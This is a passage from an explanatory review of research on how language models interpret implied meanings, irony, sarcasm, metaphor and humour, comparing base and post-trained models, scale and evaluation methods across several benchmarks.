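Comparing gains per billion parameters makes tuning look nearly four times as effective as it probably was. The GPT-3 models range from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters, and the Cohere models from 6 to 52 billion. An extra billion parameters is a much smaller proportional increase for a large model, so the gain per doubling in size is a fairer comparison. GPT-3 gains about 1.35 points per doubling, as does Cohere's base model, which went from 60.9 to 65.1 per cent. Cohere's tuned model gains about 2.2 points. Tuning still goes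 with a steeper rise, but each slope is based on only two models.

### Replies that need more context

The 600 replies included 47 generalised implicatures, such as using "some" to imply "not all", and 94 particularised ones, such as mentioning an early start to decline a nightcap. People interpreted 92.2 per cent of the generalised implicatures correctly and 83.2 per cent of the particularised ones. GPT-4, given no examples, scored 89.9 and 71.6 per cent, a gap about twice as wide.

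Giving GPT-4 thirty examples barely changed its score on particularised replies, but having it reason in writing raised the score to 81.6 per cent, close to the human average. GPT-4 evidently had the everyday knowledge these replies depend on, but applied it better over several written steps than when it had to answer at once.

For base models, the same comparison is misleading. GPT-3 scored 71.0 per cent on generalised replies, such as those that depend on what "some" implies, and 53.0 on particularised ones. BlenderBot's 2.7-billion-parameter version scored 76.1 and 44.5 per cent, while its smallest version scored 23.9 and 55.5. The two versions' scores on each type of reply add up to 100, so one version probably gave the same answer every time and the other always gave the opposite one. If so, always choosing the more common answer gets 76 per cent of the generalised replies right, and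 GPT-3's 71 per cent is no evidence of understanding. When GPT-3 was given one example, its two scores were almost equal, at 64.9 and 62.3 per cent.

### Newer base models on the same test

Yu and colleagues repeated the test without examples on six base models from two newer families, Olmo 2 and Qwen3. All of them did better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, including one with 0.6 billion parameters.

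| Base model | Parameters | Pretraining text | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 | 7 billion | 4 trillion tokens | 71.7 |
| Olmo 2 | 13 billion | 5 trillion | 70.5 |
| Olmo 2 | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 75.5 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 63.8 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 67.3 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 69.5 |

Olmo 2's 13-billion-parameter model scored almost ten points higher than Meta's OPT base model of the same size, which Ruis and colleagues had tested, so size cannot explain the improvement over older models. Yu and colleagues credit the amount and quality of the newer pretraining text. The amount alone is not a full explanation, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on nine times as much text as the smallest Olmo 2 model and still scored slightly lower, though it is also smaller.

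Within model families, Qwen3 shows the clearest effect of size. Its three models were trained on the same amount of text, and each larger one did better. In Olmo 2, the 13-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the smallest one, although Yu and colleagues describe a clear trend there too. With 600 items, each score has a standard error of nearly two points, so neither that dip nor the later rise means much. The larger Olmo 2 models were also trained on more text, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of more training text.

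The newer text may also have contained more material that resembles the test. Developers now often add instructions with answers in midtraining, which could teach a model to expect a "yes" or "no" at the end of a prompt like this one, and perhaps teach it some implicature. The 600 exchanges have been public since 2020, and BIG-Bench includes 411 of them. Yu and colleagues don't report in their main text whether they checked the training data for these exchanges, so some models may have seen the answers.

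Newer base models may have improved a lot at recognising the task from a prompt but only somewhat at interpreting replies. GPT-3 scored 68.7 per cent with five examples, only three points below the smallest Olmo 2 model with none. Testing the newer models with five examples would help to settle this, but the rerun gave them none. It also left out their fine-tuned versions, so it cannot show what tuning would add to a base model that already scores 75 per cent.

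### Base and chat versions of Llama 2

In the benchmark *PUB*, Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024) gave 14 pragmatics tasks to Meta's Llama 2 models and a few others, including base and chat versions at several sizes. They concluded that chat tuning helps small models most, and that large base models perform about as well as their chat versions.

Two of the tasks are close to the skill in question. In one, the model classifies an indirect answer as yes, no, a conditional yes, something in between or none of these. For instance, someone who is asked "Do you read science type books?" replies, "In school I need to read them." The other task uses computer-generated conversations about where people left fruit and vegetables. If a speaker who is asked about the plums says that there is a blue box in the staircase, the plums are in the box. These are the best scores that each model achieved under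 any of the scoring methods:

| Llama 2 size | Indirect answers, base (%) | Indirect answers, chat (%) | Generated conversations, base (%) | Generated conversations, chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 48.2 | 62.7 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| 13 billion | 50.6 | 53.8 | 60.1 | 63.9 |
| 70 billion | 63.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 71.5 |

The general conclusion fits the results on the generated conversations, where the largest base model overtook its chat version. It does not fit the results on indirect answers, the task most like Esther and Juan's exchange, where the largest chat model was still almost 11 points ahead.

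In a variant of that task, the researchers added a sentence that spelled out the implied meaning. The largest base model's score rose to 78.6 per cent and the chat model's to 82.0. Both still had to choose among the same five options, so trouble with the options cannot explain all of the original gap. The chat model was probably also better at working out the implied meaning.

Flan-T5, the benchmark-level model that did poorly in the original test, scored 87.0 per cent on the indirect answers. Sravanthi and colleagues note that its tuning data included the collection these answers came from, so it had been trained on similar material. The scoring method mattered even more. Flan-T5 scored 87.0 per cent when the researchers compared the probabilities of the option letters, but only 6.3 per cent when they compared the probabilities of the answers' wording. Ruis and colleagues also compared the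 probabilities of full sentences, so their low score for Flan-T5 may be weaker evidence about benchmark-level tuning than they supposed.

Training aimed at implicature can help. *Understand the Implication* (2025) reports that training models to write out their reasoning about implied meanings improved their performance, including on datasets and pragmatic tasks outside the training data. Supervised fine-tuning worked better than DPO. Because the gains carried over to new tasks, the models had learned more than the answers to one test, but they may have either gained a new skill or become better at using one they already had.

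### Harder tests of current chat models

A yes-or-no test gives a model only two readings to choose from, while *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) gives it five. Arai and Ren keep a question the same and change the situation around it. "Don't you feel cold?" might be a plain enquiry, but from a timid guest whose host is sitting beside an open, draughty window, it is a request to close the window. The wrong options are mostly meanings that the same question could have in other situations, so recognising the usual meaning of a phrase is not enough.

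On 400 difficult items, people averaged 88 per cent, while the best of 12 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67 per cent. GPT-5 scored 62 per cent and its smallest version, GPT-5 Nano, scored 45 per cent. The models often over-interpreted details. For example, when an older sibling confidently offered to carry a younger one's heavy shopping, people understood this as an offer of help, but a model interpreted it as an insult about the younger sibling's strength.

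The gap between models and people is partly due to how Arai and Ren chose the items. GPT-4o wrote the situations and their intended meanings, and the difficult set over-represents cases where people disagreed with it. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82 per cent. Better prompts raised GPT-5 Nano from 41 to 73 per cent on that set. The most effective prompt told the model to consider the question alone, then ask how the situation changed its meaning. Larger models gained little from such prompts, so small models differed from large ones partly in how much help they needed. All 12 models had been through post-training, so their scores cannot show where the skill came from.

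Implicatures from real conversation may be harder still. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested chat models on implicatures from several sources. The strongest models, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people on sentences where "some" implies "not all". But models struggled to do better than chance on 50 implicatures from recorded conversations between strangers, such as "We're close to the golf course", which implies that the speaker's family plays golf near home.

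Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also found that models often chose the right meaning without seeing the remark that was supposed to imply it. They may have picked whatever was likely to be true anyway. The original yes-or-no test is less open to this objection, because GPT-4 scored close to chance when it saw only the question and 62.6 per cent when it saw only the reply. Some replies, such as "Do fish swim?", can be understood without the question.

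### What tuning still adds

Models now seem to learn most of the skill of working out an implied yes or no during pretraining. PaLM's jump after two examples and the scores of newer base models are hard to explain otherwise, unless many test items had leaked into the training text. Tuning makes the skill easier to use, and the Cohere and Llama 2 comparisons suggest that it once improved the skill too, by up to about ten points. Those models are several years old, and their base versions were much weaker than Olmo 2.

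The missing experiment would be inexpensive to run because Olmo 2 has a public checkpoint for each training stage. Researchers could search the training text for the answers, then test every checkpoint on the same 600 exchanges, with and without examples. If the base model matched the chat model when given five examples, tuning would only be eliciting a skill the base model already had. If the base model still trailed by several points, tuning would probably be teaching some of the skill.

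## Explaining why a speaker chose certain words

Yu and colleagues ran the yes-or-no test only on base models, but they compared all the training stages on ALTPRAG, a harder test they created. In it, a model reads two replies that mean much the same and has to explain why someone would choose one over the other. For example, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks whether the other is going to the gym. A plain way to say yes is "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up." A sarcastic way is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" According to the reference answer, the plain reply is sincere and open, while the sarcastic one playfully implies that the gym is a Friday routine, which can build rapport between colleagues who enjoy banter.

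A yes-or-no test would treat these replies as identical. To explain the difference, a model has to consider what else the speaker could have said (linguists call these the alternatives). It also has to write a good paragraph, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### How the test works

Yu and colleagues took scenarios from two earlier collections and had GPT-4o write three replies for each scenario and explain each reply. Pairing the replies produced 1,298 items. Three of the researchers, who had studied pragmatics as undergraduates, checked the items and kept the 650 that all three approved. They then swapped the two replies in each item so that models had to explain both, which brought the total to 1,300. There are far fewer separate scenarios, because one scenario can supply up to three pairs.

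They tested four Qwen3 base models and matched base, SFT and DPO versions of six other models, for a total of 22. Every model received the URIAL prompt, which helps base models give coherent answers. GPT-4.1 then scored each explanation from 1 to 10 by comparing it with GPT-4o's reference. In pairwise comparisons, it also picked which of two models' explanations better matched the reference.

A model can clearly misread a speaker and still get a middling score. In one item, Callie arrives two hours late for a dinner party, and the host says how glad he is that she could fit them into her busy schedule. She jokes about being fashionably late. The base version of Olmo 2 7B explained her joke as an expression of gratitude, though it also mentioned the humorous tone, and GPT-4.1 gave the explanation a 5.

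### Gains from scale, SFT and DPO

Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored about 6 on average, while DPO models generally scored 8 or more. The true gap may be wider, because the scores exclude answers that GPT-4.1 marked as nonsense, and base models produce more of these.

Scale helped too. Llama 3.1 70B won 66 per cent of its comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on the same text. Qwen3 1.7B scored 6.48, ahead of Olmo 2 7B at 6.13, despite being about a quarter of the size. Yu and colleagues again credit Qwen3's much larger pretraining corpus, though the two families' corpora also differ in content.

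The pairwise comparisons show how much each stage of post-training added:

| Model | SFT wins against base (%) | DPO wins against SFT (%) | DPO wins against base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B | 73 | 80 | 89 |
| Olmo 2 13B | 72 | 77 | 90 |
| Olmo 2 32B | 43 | 92 | 86 |
| OLMoE (7B, 1B used per token) | 68 | 55 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 68 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 90 | 89 |

Yu and colleagues write that SFT models beat base models at every size, but Olmo 2 32B is an exception. In both the Olmo 2 and Llama families, SFT helped the largest model less than the smaller ones, and DPO helped it more. The combined gain from the two stages was about the same at every size. Large base models may already be able to write the kind of explanation that SFT teaches, while even the largest rarely write the kind that DPO favours.

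GPT-4.1 also gave a main reason for each win, which could be that the explanation better identified the speaker's goal, better explained a device such as irony, or took better account of social roles and norms. The speaker's goal was the most common reason at every stage and accounted for two thirds of the wins by the SFT version of Olmo 2 32B. After DPO, social roles, relationships and politeness became a more common reason.

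In one item, a house painter carrying a heavy tray asks his brother to move a ladder. The brother could promise to do it right away, or first say that he hadn't realised it was in the way. The base version of Olmo 2 7B recognised the willingness to help, but wrongly claimed that the reply with the excuse did not clearly offer to move the ladder. The SFT version avoided this mistake, but only because it did not discuss that reply. The DPO version compared the two replies and added that promising to act right away suits someone who wants to seem a "reliable and considerate helper".

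### Better understanding or better writing?

DPO trains a model to write answers that raters prefer, and raters may prefer fuller explanations even if they don't reflect better understanding. In the ladder example, the DPO explanation was about 50% longer than the SFT one. In another item, a skydiving instructor tells a nervous pupil that the staff have double-checked his parachute. The SFT and DPO versions of a Llama model both explained that this was meant to reassure him. GPT-4.1 rated the DPO explanation higher because it also mentioned professionalism, as GPT-4o's reference answer did. A model could win such a comparison by writing more, without understanding the instructor any better.

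*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models as judges. Most favoured longer answers, but GPT-4o and Claude marked down answers padded with filler. All five preferred a complete answer to one that had been cut short. If GPT-4.1 behaves like GPT-4o, padding alone would not explain DPO's success, but covering more points could.

A judge may also favour the style of a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the results. They measured how far a judge's win rate for its own "student" exceeded the average of that rate and a rival judge's rate for the same student. This excess averaged 24 to 28 per cent between GPT-4o and Gemini, but was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. The bias was stronger on subjective questions, which include most questions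 about tone.

GPT-4o wrote ALTPRAG's references and GPT-4.1 was the judge, so explanations in the style of GPT models may have had an advantage. If some of the post-training data also came from GPT models, as it did for Olmo 3, the SFT and DPO versions would have had more opportunity than the base models to learn that style.

To check GPT-4.1's judgments, two trained annotators rated 50 explanations from each stage and 50 pairs for each comparison between stages. The rank correlation between their scores and GPT-4.1's was 0.85 for both base and SFT models and 0.65 for DPO models. On the pairs, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56 for base against SFT, 0.73 for SFT against DPO and 0.67 for base against DPO.

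These figures make it unlikely that GPT-4.1's choices were arbitrary. The correlations cannot reveal a bias towards one training stage, because they would stay the same if GPT-4.1 gave every DPO explanation an extra point. The kappa figures are better evidence about bias, since they suggest that people also preferred the DPO explanations. But a thorough, well-written paragraph can sway people too, so their agreement does not show that the DPO models understood the speakers better.

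Tests that require no writing avoid this problem. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, gave 48 models multiple-choice questions about pragmatics and about other people's thoughts, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the options. Fine-tuned models still did better than base models, but by less than 3 points for a model scoring 60 per cent. Moving from models of up to 8 billion parameters to models of up to 32 billion added about 6 points. Post-training therefore seems to improve understanding somewhat, though probably by less than the ALTPRAG win rates suggest.

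Researchers could run a similar check on ALTPRAG. Each pair of replies already comes with two approved explanations, so they could show a checkpoint one reply and measure which explanation it assigns a higher probability. They should also test models from other developers, because the Allen Institute for AI post-trained all six models that Yu and colleagues compared across stages.

### Training aimed at pragmatics

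General post-training covers many tasks, so its effect on pragmatics is partly a side effect. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Pragmatics in Large Language Models*, applied preference optimisation directly to social and pragmatic questions. They used DPO only on the model's deeper layers and got their best results with SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations with answers from people. They reported that pragmatic ability improved without a loss of general ability.

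*PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on two newer Qwen3 models and found little benefit. On PragMega, a test covering several kinds of pragmatic inference, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 73.4 to 67.5 per cent and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 81.7 to 77.5. Scores on the yes-or-no test and ALTPRAG hardly changed. The PragMega scores have standard errors of about 3 points, so the drops are uncertain. Park and colleagues also had to adapt the method to models that reason in writing, so the experiment was not an exact repeat of the original.

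Their own method, PragReST, uses no human labels and no stronger model as a teacher. For Qwen3 14B, it works as follows:

1. The model invents 6,000 short scenarios, each with a question about an implied meaning and an answer. It then judges their quality, and the researchers keep the better half.
2. The model answers the questions with a prompt that tells it to compare what the speaker said with what they would have said if they had meant something else. In the gym example, a colleague who only wanted to confirm the plan could have said yes, so the rhetorical question suggests a joke about a routine.
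3. The researchers keep 2,816 answers that the model judges correct and use nearly all of them for SFT. They remove the special prompt from the training examples, so the model learns to make the comparison without being told to.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers, again as judged by a copy of the original model.

The judge agreed with people only 80 per cent of the time on the 100 examples that both checked, but scores still rose on all four tests. A control version followed the same steps but used a general prompt about context and implied meaning instead of the comparison with alternatives.

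| Qwen3 14B | PragMega (%) | Yes-or-no test (%) | MetoQA (%) | ALTPRAG (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.7 | 82.7 | 71.8 | 7.78 |
| Control version | 84.6 | 84.3 | 76.2 | 8.07 |
| PragReST | 85.8 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 8.14 |
| People | 86.4 | 86.2 | 80.0 | no score |

MetoQA tests metonymy, as when a waiter calls a customer "the ham sandwich". On the three tests scored as percentages, PragReST gained 5.5 points on average and the control version gained 3.0, so more than half of the gain came without the special prompt. On ALTPRAG, the two versions performed almost equally. The average gain was 5.4 points for Qwen3 8B, 5.3 for a Gemma model and 6.7 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

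The skill transferred to tests that the models had not written themselves, and other abilities declined very little. Mathematics and truthfulness scores stayed almost the same for both Qwen3 models. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the smaller model lost about one point and the larger one gained about two.

PragReST seems to elicit a skill the models already had more than it teaches a new one. The models wrote their own training data, so they could already produce most of the correct answers when given a suitable prompt. However, all of them had already been through post-training, so the experiment cannot show whether the skill came from pretraining.

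The results also give another reason to doubt ALTPRAG's ten-point score. Before PragReST, Qwen3 8B scored 7.24, while the DPO models that Yu and colleagues tested typically scored 8 or more, although both teams used GPT-4.1 and the same scoring method. Yet Qwen3 8B scored 80.3 per cent on the yes-or-no test, well above any of the Olmo 2 base models. The Olmo and Llama models may only have learned to write explanations that GPT-4.1 rates highly, though differences in prompting could also have affected the scores.

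PragReST mainly reduced overly literal readings. On PragMega, errors from missing the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22, and errors from reading too literally fell from 30 to 15. Unsupported inferences did not become less common. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Born Pragmatic, Trained to Hallucinate?*, found that models often read implied meanings into literal statements and that RLHF made this worse. A prompt demanding a strict reading reversed the tendency, so the models could read literally but did not do so by default. A model can therefore get better at recognizing implied meanings and also become more likely to infer ones the speaker did not intend.

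### Learning from an expert's explanations

*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong et al., 2026) takes its explanations from 47 hours of human expert commentary on *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama full of polite insults. In one scene, a consort congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant so quickly. Everyone knows that the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the remark hints that the child may not be his.

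The team trained Qwen3 8B on 338 worked explanations based on the commentary, combined with several rounds of reinforcement learning. Its score on multiple-choice questions about intentions, listeners' conclusions and politeness rose from 36.8 to 67.0 per cent. In a separate test of the supervised fine-tuning stage, correct explanations added 25.5 points and explanations with shuffled content added only 2.8, so the model was learning from the content of the explanations and not just the answer format. Reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning made no difference.

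This looks more like teaching a new skill than PragReST does, but the skill was narrow. When the model had to describe in its own words how each listener would react, its score rose only from 26.9 to 27.4 per cent. Even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored only 58.4 per cent. On an outside English pragmatics test, the trained model gained less than 2 points.

Kang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning after SFT made correct answers more frequent but left pass@8, the share of questions answered correctly at least once in eight attempts, at about 93 per cent. They took this to support Yue and colleagues' view that such training only makes existing abilities more reliable. But random guessing on a four-option question succeeds at least once in eight attempts 90 per cent of the time, so pass@8 could not have risen much even if the model had gained a new ability. Kang and colleagues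 acknowledge this and corrected for guessing in their later analysis.

### Do pragmatics and theory of mind share components?

Explaining the sarcastic gym reply seems to require theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for internal components that models use for both pragmatics and theory of mind. If models have them, pragmatic skill may be part of a more general ability to reason about people.

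Across the 48 models tested, accuracy on theory of mind correlated with accuracy on pragmatics at 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than two tests of general language ability did. This fits the idea that the two skills share components, but the correlation could also arise because better models are better at most things.

For more direct evidence, the researchers borrowed a method from brain imaging. They gave 20 models stories that require reasoning about someone's mind and control stories that do not. In one story about minds, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, so he will look in the wrong place. One control story also involves outdated information, but it is in a printed bus timetable rather than in someone's mind.

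The researchers then identified the units (single numbers in a model's internal activity) that responded most differently to the two kinds of story. They set these units to zero, up to 1 per cent of the total, and tested the model again. For comparison, they also set to zero an equal number of units whose responses differed least.

Switching off the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics, but only slightly more than switching off the comparison units did. The pragmatics score fell by 0.30 on the log-odds scale, just 0.07 more than it fell with the comparison units off. Roughly three quarters of the drop therefore came from losing units, whatever their role.

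The results supported five of the researchers' six predictions. The sixth was that the damage would be greater for pragmatics than for general language ability, but the difference was too uncertain to confirm it. Switching off the theory-of-mind units also harmed entity tracking, the ability to keep track of where things are and how they change. Some of the shared components may therefore track the facts of a story, rather than minds in particular.

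The units identified with stories about communication were expected to matter most for pragmatics, but switching them off did not have the predicted effect. Most of the positive results came from units identified with stories about false beliefs and economic games. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. Their main analysis pooled base and fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show whether the overlap forms during pretraining. Repeating the experiment on matched checkpoints would show whether DPO strengthens these units or mainly changes how models write about what they have understood.

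## Irony, sarcasm, metaphor and humour

ALTPRAG includes sarcastic replies, but Yu and colleagues' main scores combine them with every other kind of reply. Other researchers have tested irony, metaphor and humour separately. Their results show how hard each one is for current models, but less about where the skill comes from, because nearly all the models they tested had already been post-trained.

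### What a listener has to do

In an example from *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022), Stefan and Kim are fighting in the back seat of a car on a holiday, and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." As with Grice's "fine friend", a listener has to see that the father can't mean this and work out what he does mean. Models were given four explanations to choose from: he doesn't want to hear the arguments (the correct answer), he enjoys them (the literal reading), he is glad of the air conditioning, or he has remembered his wife's birthday.

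The same words would be sincere on a quiet drive. When Hu and colleagues removed the stories and left only the remarks, accuracy fell more for irony than for any other task, for both people and models.

Sarcasm is usually irony that mocks someone, so the listener also has to identify the target. *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (Gole and Miranskyy, 2025) gives the example of an online thread about a political debate. One person loves the President, another can't wait for the next event, and a third writes, "Oh, the suspense is killing me!"

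Metaphor requires the listener to work out which features of one thing apply to another. When Bob says of an investment company, "The investors are squirrels collecting nuts," he means that they buy stocks in the hope of a later profit. The listener has to apply squirrels' habit of saving for later and ignore their taste for nuts. Understanding a metaphor depends more on general knowledge than on the situation, and removing the story hurt performance less for metaphor than for irony.

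In the humour test, the model chooses the funniest ending to a joke. In one joke, Martha buys a whole chocolate pie, and the shop attendant asks whether to cut it into four or eight pieces. "Four pieces, please; I'm on a diet," she says. The listener has to know that the number of pieces doesn't change the amount of pie, and notice that Martha is ignoring this. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) contrasts puns, which mostly require common sense and knowing what words mean, with topical jokes, which may require knowing about a particular news story.

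### Why early results could not separate size from tuning

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on these tasks and on four others: deceit, indirect requests, remarks that break Grice's maxims, and judging whether two sentences form a coherent story. The best two models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and a version of Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters, came close to human accuracy on some tasks. Across the models, scores were lowest for humour, irony and remarks that break the maxims. Hu and colleagues suggest that models may not fully represent the social expectations that speakers break in all three.

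Text-davinci-002 chose the right punchline only 55 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it far more often chose a silly ending, such as a character being squirted in the face with whipped cream, than one that was not funny. It had apparently learned roughly what jokes look like, but not always what makes them work.

On the other tasks, the better models' mistakes were mostly literal readings, such as taking the father's remark at face value. When the researchers shuffled the words of the stories, these models still did reasonably well on most tasks, with metaphor the main exception. Some of their correct answers may therefore have come from noticing a word like "fighting" near "pleasant".

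Accuracy rose sharply among models with more than a billion parameters, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of tuning, and Hu and colleagues say they did not design it to. The only model without instruction tuning or similar training was GPT-2, which had just 117 million parameters. Size was clearly not the only influence, since Flan-T5 did better than Tk-Instruct and both are tuned models with 3 billion parameters.

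### From short stories to television dialogue

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, reused most of these stories in a newer benchmark of 1,886 multiple-choice questions, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. They added the yes-or-no exchanges from the test with Esther and Juan, and 60 harder questions per language based on dialogue from the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* (English) and *My Own Swordsman* (Chinese). In one English scene, a man with a stiff neck says he relishes the thought of a stranger rubbing oil into his body, meaning he does not want a massage.

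Cao and colleagues tested eight models, all of them tuned. These are some of the English results, in per cent:

| | Irony, short stories | Irony, television dialogue | Humour, short jokes | Humour, television dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 97 | 95 | 100 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80 | 85 | 93 | 62 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77 | 50 | 73 | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 | 47 | 57 | 28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65 | 48 | 63 | 27 |
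| Llama-3-8B | 53 | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| Native speakers | not tested | 85 | not tested | 66 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 20 | 20 |

Each television score is based on only 20 questions, so Gemini's lead over native speakers on irony could be chance. Llama-3.3-70B's 37-point deficit is much less likely to be chance. The humour scores also partly measure agreement with the scriptwriters, because Cao and colleagues counted only the original punchline as correct, and native speakers chose it just two thirds of the time.

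Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families generally did better. The Llama models come from different releases, though, so they differ in training as well as size.

Averaged over irony, humour and the maxims, every model did worse on television dialogue than on the short items. After adjusting for other differences, such as model size, the odds of a correct answer were about half as high on the dialogue. Cao and colleagues suggest that this is because models must combine information from several turns and pick up less explicit social cues. Native speakers answered most of the dialogue questions correctly, but the researchers did not test them on the short items, so it is unclear how much their scores would also have dropped.

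Models may also have seen the English stories in training, since these have been public for several years. This cannot fully explain the drop, because the drop was about as large on the researchers' newly adapted Chinese versions.

Literal readings were still the models' most common mistake, making up 54 per cent of their errors on irony in the English dialogue, compared with 45 per cent of native speakers' errors. In Chinese, they made up 76 per cent of the models' errors and 15 per cent of native speakers' errors, although the native speakers made only about 20 errors.

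### Language background and reasoning prompts

If models learn irony and humour largely from text, they should do better in languages that make up more of their training text. The benchmark results partly support this. Across all tasks, the four models from Chinese developers averaged 67.4 per cent in English and 70.7 per cent in Chinese, while the four from American developers averaged 66.1 per cent in English and 56.3 per cent in Chinese. Gemini scored about 93 per cent in both languages, so the gap in the American average came almost entirely from the three Llama models.

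Cao and colleagues note that only about 8 per cent of Llama 3's pretraining data was multilingual, while DeepSeek's developers have reported a heavy emphasis on Chinese. This is some of the better evidence that pretraining affects these skills, but it is indirect, because developers may also use more Chinese in post-training and the two groups of models differ in many other ways.

The researchers also tried two kinds of prompt that made models reason in writing before answering. One asked for general step-by-step reasoning, and the other asked what the speaker was thinking, feeling or trying to do. On television dialogue, the prompt about the speaker raised average accuracy from 49.6 to 52.9 per cent in English and from 47.9 to 53.8 per cent in Chinese. The general reasoning prompt slightly lowered accuracy in English and slightly raised it in Chinese.

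The effects also varied between models. Over the whole benchmark, the prompt about the speaker raised Llama-3.3-70B's English score from 66.8 to 70.6 per cent but lowered Gemini's from 93.5 to 91.8. This prompt reduced the share of errors that were literal, while general reasoning slightly increased it. Some errors only shifted from the literal reading to another wrong interpretation. Cao and colleagues had switched off or minimised some models' default reasoning, so the models might score differently in everyday use.

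### Playful comments on Chinese social media

People online often write for readers who already know the background, whereas scriptwriters want viewers to get the joke. Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Really Didn't Get That?*, collected indirect and playful comments from four Chinese platforms, with the posts and replies that preceded them. Eight models wrote five-option questions about what the comments meant, and human annotators checked and corrected these, leaving 4,735 questions. The same models then answered them. Most models did better on questions they had written themselves, and each model's main score excludes those questions.

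Models averaged 68.7 per cent, while people scored 90.8 per cent on a random sample of 300 questions. When models saw the comment without the conversation before it, they averaged 29.6 per cent, not far above the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

Qwen 3.5 9B scored highest, at 81.4 per cent, well ahead of GPT 5.5 at 63.0 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.7. A model with 9 billion parameters can therefore outperform leading commercial models at this task. Its Chinese origin does not explain its lead, since Kimi K2.6, also from a Chinese developer, scored only 63.3 per cent. The ranking is somewhat uncertain because no two models were scored on exactly the same questions, and the questions varied greatly in difficulty depending on which model wrote them.

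Hong and colleagues found that models often recognised that a comment was ironic but misjudged the commenter's attitude. Under a news story about a person with Down syndrome who had become a lawyer, one user mocked the "age of grand correctness" and joked that Kardashian would collapse at the news. DeepSeek interpreted this as a tribute to the lawyer's achievement. In response to an advertisement promoting a religious visa as a way for people with enough money to emigrate, a user altered a Buddhist saying to joke that the Buddha ferries only the wealthy across. GPT treated this as serious moral criticism, but the annotators saw it mainly as amusement.

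DeepSeek's mistake could be a side effect of post-training, in which developers discourage chat models from producing offensive text. A model trained this way might choose a kind interpretation even if it could recognise the cruel one. Hong and colleagues did not test base models, so their results cannot confirm this.

### Sarcasm detection improves with size

Gole and Miranskyy studied the effect of model size more directly by fine-tuning models to detect sarcasm in political Reddit comments. Reddit users often mark sarcasm with "/s", which provides labels without extra annotation. The training set contained 13,668 comments and the test set 3,406, half of them sarcastic.

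| Model or method | Parameters | Correct after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada | 0.4 billion | 73.8 |
| GPT-3 babbage | 1.3 billion | 75.5 |
| GPT-3 curie | 6.7 billion | 78.1 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 175 billion | 81.0 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 83.5 |
| Classifier based on word pairs | not applicable | 77 |
| People, on average | not applicable | 83 |

Accuracy rose slowly with size in both the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, by about 0.8 points per doubling for GPT-3. The smaller Llama 2 model outperformed the largest GPT-3 model despite having a twenty-fifth as many parameters. The comparison is uneven, though, because Gole and Miranskyy reported the best result from 108 combinations of training settings for each Llama size but used only the default settings for GPT-3.

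The classifier based on word pairs had no pretraining, so its only information about politics came from the training comments, yet it did better than the two smallest GPT-3 models. Much of the accuracy on this test must therefore come from learning which phrases mark sarcasm on Reddit. Larger models probably also use some background knowledge, but even the best one missed cases that depended on it. For example, it did not detect the sarcasm when someone replied "I'm officially an atheist now" to the news that Morgan Freeman had endorsed Clinton. The joke probably refers to Freeman's role as God in the film *Bruce Almighty*.

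Yi, Xia and Long (2025), in *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning*, show how narrow this kind of training can be. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on two collections of tweets. It scored 0.78 and 0.70 when trained and tested on the same collection, but only 0.43 and 0.55 when trained on one and tested on the other.

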